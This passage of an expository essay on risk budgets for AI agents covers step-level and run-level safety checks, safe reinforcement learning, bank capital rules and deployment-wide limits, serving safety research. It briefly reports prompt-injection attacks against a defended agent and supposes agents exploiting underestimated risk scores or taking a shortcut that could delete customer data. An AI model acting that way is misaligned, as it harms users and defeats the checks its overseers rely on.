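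Checking each action before the agent takes it can prevent harm that a check of the finished run could only detect afterward. It also shows which action broke a rule, so a developer knows what to fix. Some rules, such as never sending passwords outside the company, must hold at every step, however well the rest of the run goes.

Step-level choices can sometimes limit gradual drift too. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement. With GPT-4, now an old model, the tweets tended to become more toxic in 76% of runs. When the model first wrote its own safety rules and then used safety scores to help choose among several candidates in each round, the share fell to 37%.

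False alarms add up over a run, just as harms do. If a check wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, independently at each step, it interrupts 63% of harmless 100-step runs. Raising the check's threshold reduces these interruptions but lets more harmful actions through.

In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety and security, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting both step-level and trajectory-level measures. They consider step-level measures best for debugging and for rules that allow no exceptions, and say ordinary software should check such rules where possible. Trajectory-level measures are better for deciding whether to release an agent in a high-risk field, where the harm usually comes from a completed piece of work. They also recommend reporting how many steps an agent takes before its first violation, which distinguishes agents that fail immediately from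 those that drift into failure later. A violation rate per step doesn't determine the rate per run, because the violations can be concentrated in a few runs or spread over many.

Qi and colleagues mention a catastrophe rate below 0.1% of runs in high-risk test scenarios as an example of a release threshold. A developer would need about 3,000 independent test runs without a catastrophe to be 95% confident of meeting that threshold. Even then, the remaining risk accumulates across runs, as it does across steps.

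## Risk budgets for long tasks

A risk budget combines a trajectory-level limit with a check at every step. The developer sets the total risk allowed for the whole task, each action uses up part of it, and the agent may take only actions whose risk fits within what is left. Each check therefore accounts for the risk the agent has already taken, which an ordinary stepwise limit does not.

### Drawing on a fixed total

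Let $D$ be the total chance of harm that the developer accepts, and let $p_t$ be the chance that step $t$ causes harm, given everything known about the run so far. The agent may act if $p_t$ is at most the remaining budget $B_t$, which then falls by $p_t$:

$$B_1 = D, \qquad B_{t+1} = B_t - p_t.$$

The charges add up to at most $D$ in any run, so by the union bound the chance of any harm is also at most $D$, even if nobody notices a harm when it happens. The agent can decide as it goes where to spend the budget, which an equal split doesn't allow.

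Suppose the software agent has a budget of 1%:

| Proposed action | Budget left | Charge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 200 edits on a separate branch | 1.0% | 0.1% in total | Allow |
| Change the live database | 0.9% | 0.5% | Allow |
| Delete the old backups | 0.4% | 0.6% | Refuse |
| Copy the backups elsewhere, then delete them | 0.4% | 0.1% | Allow |

The check would have allowed the agent to delete the backups at the start of the task, and it blocks the deletion later only because of the risk the agent has taken since.

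Safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents that must respect safety limits, usually budgets damage instead of probability. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a safety cost and a limit $d$ on the total of that cost. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, make the remaining budget part of the agent's state, a technique called state augmentation. Without discounting, the budget starts at $z_0 = d$ and changes by

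$$z_{t+1} = z_t - l(s_t, a_t),$$

where $l$ is the safety cost of the step. An agent that minimises static CVaR tracks its target in much the same way, but it may carry on after missing the target, whereas here overspending incurs an infinite penalty.

An agent can track its remaining budget instead of its full history. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes this budget as the number of units of damage the agent can still suffer, and argues that this number and the current state are enough to choose the best action. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that must plan for the worst of several models, and uses it to turn the limit on the whole run into a constraint at each step.

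*Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) points out that the budget adds no information when a language-model agent has its full history in context, because the agent could compute the budget from that history. Keeping the budget in separate software is still safer, since agents lose track of rules stated many turns earlier.

### Budgets on average and budgets in every run

Suppose the damage budget is 10. One policy causes damage of 10 in every run, and another causes none in 90% of runs and 100 in the rest. Both average 10, so both satisfy the usual constraint on expected damage, but only the first stays within budget in every run.

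Sootla and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they trained agents to balance a double pendulum. Agents that had to stay within a budget on average concentrated on the task from some starting positions and on safety from others, so their safety costs varied widely. Agents that tracked the remaining budget did best overall. When the researchers kept the penalty for exceeding the budget but hid the remaining budget from the agent, it left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task.

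A guarantee for every run is hard to achieve in practice. Sootla and colleagues had to replace the infinite penalty with a finite one. Raising it to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, but at 10,000 some runs exceeded it again, probably for numerical reasons. A few runs also exceeded the budget in a harder navigation task. The method doesn't prevent violations during training either, although *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that adjusting the initial budget as training proceeds can reduce them.

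In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), Ji, Ramesh and colleagues applied the same design to text, with each token drawing on a safety budget. They prove that an optimal policy with a finite expected cost is safe with probability one. Their practical version, which searches among possible continuations, produced safe responses 91.04% of the time with one model and 100% with another. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that finding even a roughly optimal policy that never exceeds its budget is NP-hard in general, and gives efficient methods whose policies may exceed the budget slightly.

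An intermediate option is to limit the chance of overspending. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies such a limit separately to each starting budget. Under a single 5% limit across all budgets, an agent could overspend in 10% of tasks with small budgets and still meet the limit, if it never overspent in tasks with large budgets and the two were equally common.

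Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) explain in *Beyond Hard Constraints* that subtracting each cost from the budget can fail to keep even the average cost within the limit. Their method allows an action only if the lowest expected cost of that action and everything after it fits within the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and an action costs nothing now, but leads with equal probability to a state where finishing costs at least 2 or one where it costs at least 18. The lowest expected cost is 10, so the method allows the action. In the first state the agent still has a budget of 10 and may use all of it, while in the second it can't avoid incurring 18, so the average cost could be 14.

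Brahmanage and Kumar therefore change the budget according to where the agent arrives. Without discounting, the new budget is

$$\delta' = V(s') + \delta - Q(s,a),$$

where $\delta$ is the old budget, $Q(s,a)$ is the lowest expected cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the new state. In the example, the agent has 2 in the first state and 18 in the second, so it can always continue and the average stays at 10. However, the budget has grown in exactly the runs that went badly. This is suitable for fuel or delays, which can average out over many runs, but not for a loss that the developer can't afford even once.

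The same caution applies to tasks without an end. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add the accumulated violation to the state and use a penalty with a bounded slope. Their method's total violation after $T$ steps grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average per step shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing.

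Damage budgets generally handle rare catastrophes poorly. A strict budget for every run rules out any action with even a tiny chance of exceeding it, which may rule out everything useful. If only damage that has already happened counts against the budget, near misses don't reduce it, so the agent can take the same 0.1% risk 1,000 times and still have its full budget. Deducting each action's probability of catastrophe from a risk budget avoids both problems.

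### Budgets for language-model agents

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model agent one risk budget for a whole workflow. Before each step, the system samples several possible outputs, scores how dangerous each looks, and takes a weighted average of the worst scores. If this average is below the remaining budget, the agent proceeds. If the two are equal, the agent takes the step and then stops. If the average is higher, the system undoes the proposal, rules out that action and asks for another. After a set number of failed attempts, such as three, it returns a safe default response and ends the task.

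With GPT-5.2, instructions that an attacker inserted into the prompt succeeded 48% of the time with the defence and 70% without it. When there was no attack, task success was slightly higher with the defence, at 94.75% against 92%. Removing the budget raised the attackers' success to 81%, so the limit matters, but Pan and colleagues didn't compare the shared budget with a separate limit for each step using the same scores. The scores also aren't probabilities, so the recommended budget of 20 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of harm.

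Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, relate the limit to measured harm. Their system keeps a ledger of harmful events in each run, and stops the agent and hands over to a person when the next action's risk score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they replay recorded runs. With $n$ recorded runs and a target $\alpha$, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of runs with harm before the stop}}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

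The study used 492 recorded runs, so a 5% target allows harm in at most 23 of them. If future runs resemble the recorded ones, the chance of harm in a new run is at most 5%, averaged over the possible samples of recorded runs. The rate in a particular batch can be higher.

A second threshold, set for comparison, limited the number of harmful events per executed action. This rate stayed below its target because it averaged each harmful action with many harmless ones. But at three of the four settings shown, as many runs contained harm as with no gate (13.3% for one pair of settings and 22.5% for the other).

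### Renewing a limit

A budget protects the whole task only if it never resets. Suppose an agent has a 1% limit on the chance of harm in each window of ten steps, and the limit starts afresh for each of 100 windows. If it uses the full limit every time, the chance of harm over the 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%.$$

The total risk allowed can grow without anyone deciding to raise it, because the budget might reset with each session, each day, or each copy of the agent that takes over part of the work. A rolling limit of 1% on any ten consecutive steps prevents the agent from using 1% at the end of one ten-step period and another 1% at the start of the next. But an agent that takes a 0.1% risk at every step always stays within this limit, and its chance of causing harm over 1,000 steps is again 63%.

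If the charge were refunded after every harmless outcome, the agent would get its budget back every time except when harm occurred, so it could repeat a 0.5% risk indefinitely. By the 139th attempt, the cumulative chance of harm would be above one half. A charge can therefore be refunded only if the agent never took the risk.

Some limits are called budgets even though they never deplete. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, lists budgets for tool calls, tokens, time and risk. Its formula for the risk budget caps the chance that a single change to the network breaks a rule, so 100 changes could each use the full amount. *DreamGuard* (2026) smooths its risk scores with a moving average and a recent window, so older evidence fades. This can reveal a rise in danger, but if the scores stay low, the average does too, no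 matter how long the run is.

### What bank capital rules do instead

Bank regulators also use a moving window to measure risk. Under the rules in the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank that used its own model had to calculate its ten-trading-day VaR daily, at a tail level of 1%. It had to hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times the average VaR over the last 60 business days, whichever was higher. If the previous day's VaR was $12 million and the 60-day average was $10 million, the bank had to hold $30 million.

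The Committee gave two reasons for the factor of three. Losses could accumulate over much longer than ten days, and models could be wrong, for instance because extreme price movements are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Banks whose models performed badly against actual results faced a higher factor. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* notes that scaling a ten-day VaR to a year by the square root of time would imply a factor of five. By the same calculation, a factor of three covers about 90 trading days.

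The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out the current rules, which use expected shortfall, the banking term for CVaR, at a tail level of 2.5%. For normally distributed losses, this equals 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for VaR at 1%. The two measures differ more when there are rare large losses, which VaR can miss.

Banks still calculate the figure daily from a ten-day base, but they scale it up for risks that take longer to sell or hedge, with horizons of up to 120 days. They must also calibrate it to the worst 12 months for their portfolio since at least 2007. A separate model covers default risk, using a one-year VaR at a tail level of 0.1%.

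Neither rule limits the total risk a bank takes over its lifetime. Even with a perfect model and independent windows, the chance that a bank's losses exceed a 1% ten-day VaR at least once in 100 windows, or about four years, is the same 63%. The bank can usually survive this because its capital exceeds its VaR and later profits can replace what it lost. Its capital is the real budget. A risk reduces that budget only if it leads to a loss, and the bank must then raise more capital or cut its positions.

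*Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) develops this connection formally. In one example, a plant manager's risk is the initial capital needed to meet a series of cash-flow targets. For some preferences, the manager must track accumulated wealth to plan, much as an agent tracks its remaining budget.

Banks assess risk over longer horizons for assets that are hard to sell, which suggests that AI agents should treat actions that are hard to undo more strictly. But while capital can cover a bank's losses, it can't make a leaked password secret again or bring back a life, so recomputing the same limit every ten steps is a weaker safeguard for an agent than for a bank.

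### When nobody knows how long the task will be

An agent can keep within a fixed total without knowing the number of steps if its allowances shrink quickly enough. One schedule gives step $t$ the allowance

$$d_t = D \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \cdots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, so the allowances add up to exactly $D$ over an endless task. For $D = 1\%$, they are:

| Step | Allowance | Share of the total released so far |
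|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61% | 61% |
| 10 | 6 in 100,000 | 94% |
| 100 | 6 in 10 million | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 6 in a billion | 99.94% |

This is very restrictive late in a task. If the developer had known the task would take 100 steps, an equal split would have allowed a risk of 0.01% at step 100, about 160 times as much. Letting the agent carry unused allowances forward helps a lot, because an agent that only reads files for 99 steps would then have almost the whole 1% available at step 100.

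A developer who expects about 100 steps could instead release 1% of the remaining budget at each step. The allowance at step 100 would then be about 4 in 100,000, which is 60 times the figure in the table, but by step 1,000 it would be slightly lower than the table's figure for that step.

### Stopping or asking for more

When the budget runs out, the agent must either stop or ask for a new one. Stopping can cause harm if the agent has moved only half of a database. The check should therefore reserve enough of the budget to finish or reverse whatever the agent starts. If starting the move uses 0.2% and completing it uses another 0.3%, an agent with 0.4% left should not begin. Brahmanage and Kumar's rule does this for expected costs, because it counts the next step plus the lowest-cost way to continue.

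Asking for a larger risk budget involves a person in the decision, but it can also repeat the renewal error. After 100 approvals, each for a 1% risk of harm, the total chance of harm can again reach 63%. A reviewer who considers only future harm has no reason to refuse the hundredth request after granting the first, because the earlier risks didn't lead to harm and the new request adds only 1%.

Someone who wants to limit the total risk of a long task must count past risks even when they caused no harm, as Machina recommended. The reviewer should see the total so far and take any increase in the task's budget from a larger budget with its own limit. A developer may have good reason to raise the task's budget, for example because the task has turned out to be more valuable, but should record this as accepting more risk.

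### Paralysis, waste and bad estimates

A small budget can stop nearly all useful work. At strict settings, the gates that Yu and colleagues tested stopped almost every run, especially with one of the two models. Yu and colleagues also prove that a gate must block some safe requests when it can't distinguish them from dangerous ones. If 20% of otherwise identical requests are harmful, and the harmful requests let through can make up at most 5% of all requests, the gate must block at least 75% of the safe ones. In such cases, giving the gate better information about the history helps more than changing its threshold.

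Small overestimates can also exhaust the budget. If the check assigns a 0.01% risk to reading each harmless file, the agent uses up a 1% budget after reading 100 files.

An agent with risk budget left near the end of a task has the opposite problem, because it has no other use for what remains. Suppose it has 0.6% left and can save one minute by taking a shortcut with a 0.5% chance of deleting a customer's data. The shortcut fits within the budget, so an agent that cares only about speed will take it. Unspent budget was a sign of poor performance in Sootla and colleagues' experiment, but a developer might be glad to see it. A penalty for expected harm can discourage the shortcut, while the budget still limits total risk.

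Every charge also depends on an estimate, and the agent is a poor source for it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) finds that models often recognise a command as dangerous when asked directly, but miss the danger in a record of actions or carry out the command themselves. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how much more of a resource budget they would need. Stronger agents were not reliably better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. These budgets covered resources such as computation, so the result is only indirect evidence about how well agents estimate harm.

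Errors in risk estimates do more harm when the agent chooses among actions, because it tends to pick the ones whose risk the check underestimates. Suppose several equally useful actions each have a true risk of 0.1%, but the estimates vary between 0.01% and 1%. An agent trying to conserve its risk budget will choose an action estimated at 0.01%. A 1% budget then allows 100 such actions, whose true total risk is about 9.5%.

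A separate program should therefore estimate the risk of each step, preferably overestimating it rather than underestimating it. The bound from Bengio and colleagues could serve as this estimate, which would be subtracted from the risk budget $D$ at each step. If the bound holds throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total chance of harm is at most $D + \delta$. This method would still need a practical way to calculate the bound.

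### From one action to a whole deployment

A risk budget for one task requires an agreed definition of a task. A user might ask for a new website in one request or in 50, and an agent might pass parts of the work to other agents. If each request or agent receives its own budget, dividing the work increases the total permitted risk. Agents working on parts of a task should therefore draw on the budget of the agent that assigned the work, and return what they don't use.

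The same problem recurs above the level of a single task, because a developer that runs an agent millions of times is making one decision with millions of steps, each a complete trajectory. Suppose the agent takes 100 steps per run and runs a million times, 1,000 times for each of 1,000 companies. The table shows the risk allowed per step when a 1% limit applies to different units and is split equally among the steps in each unit.

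| Unit with a 1% limit | Chance of harm allowed per step | Expected harms in a million runs, at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| One run | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All runs for one company | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| The whole deployment | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 |

Keeping the chance of any harm across a deployment of one million runs to 1% requires a risk of at most about 1 in 100 million per run. Testing can't directly establish that the risk is this low, because 95% confidence would require about 300 million independent runs without harm, 300 times as many as in the deployment. The developer would have to rely on measures that make the harm impossible or reversible, such as withholding permissions and keeping backups that the agent can't reach.

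Such a strict limit would be unreasonable for minor harms. The benefits also grow with the number of runs, and a company can compensate users for an occasional corrupted file, so it makes sense to let the permitted number of these harms grow with use. The tasks that should share a risk budget depend on who could not recover from the loss. If a user could lose their only copy of some files, the budget should cover every task that touches those files. If a failure could destroy a company, the budget should cover every agent the company runs. If a catastrophe could affect everyone, the budget should cover more than one developer's whole deployment, because other developers' systems add to the same total risk.
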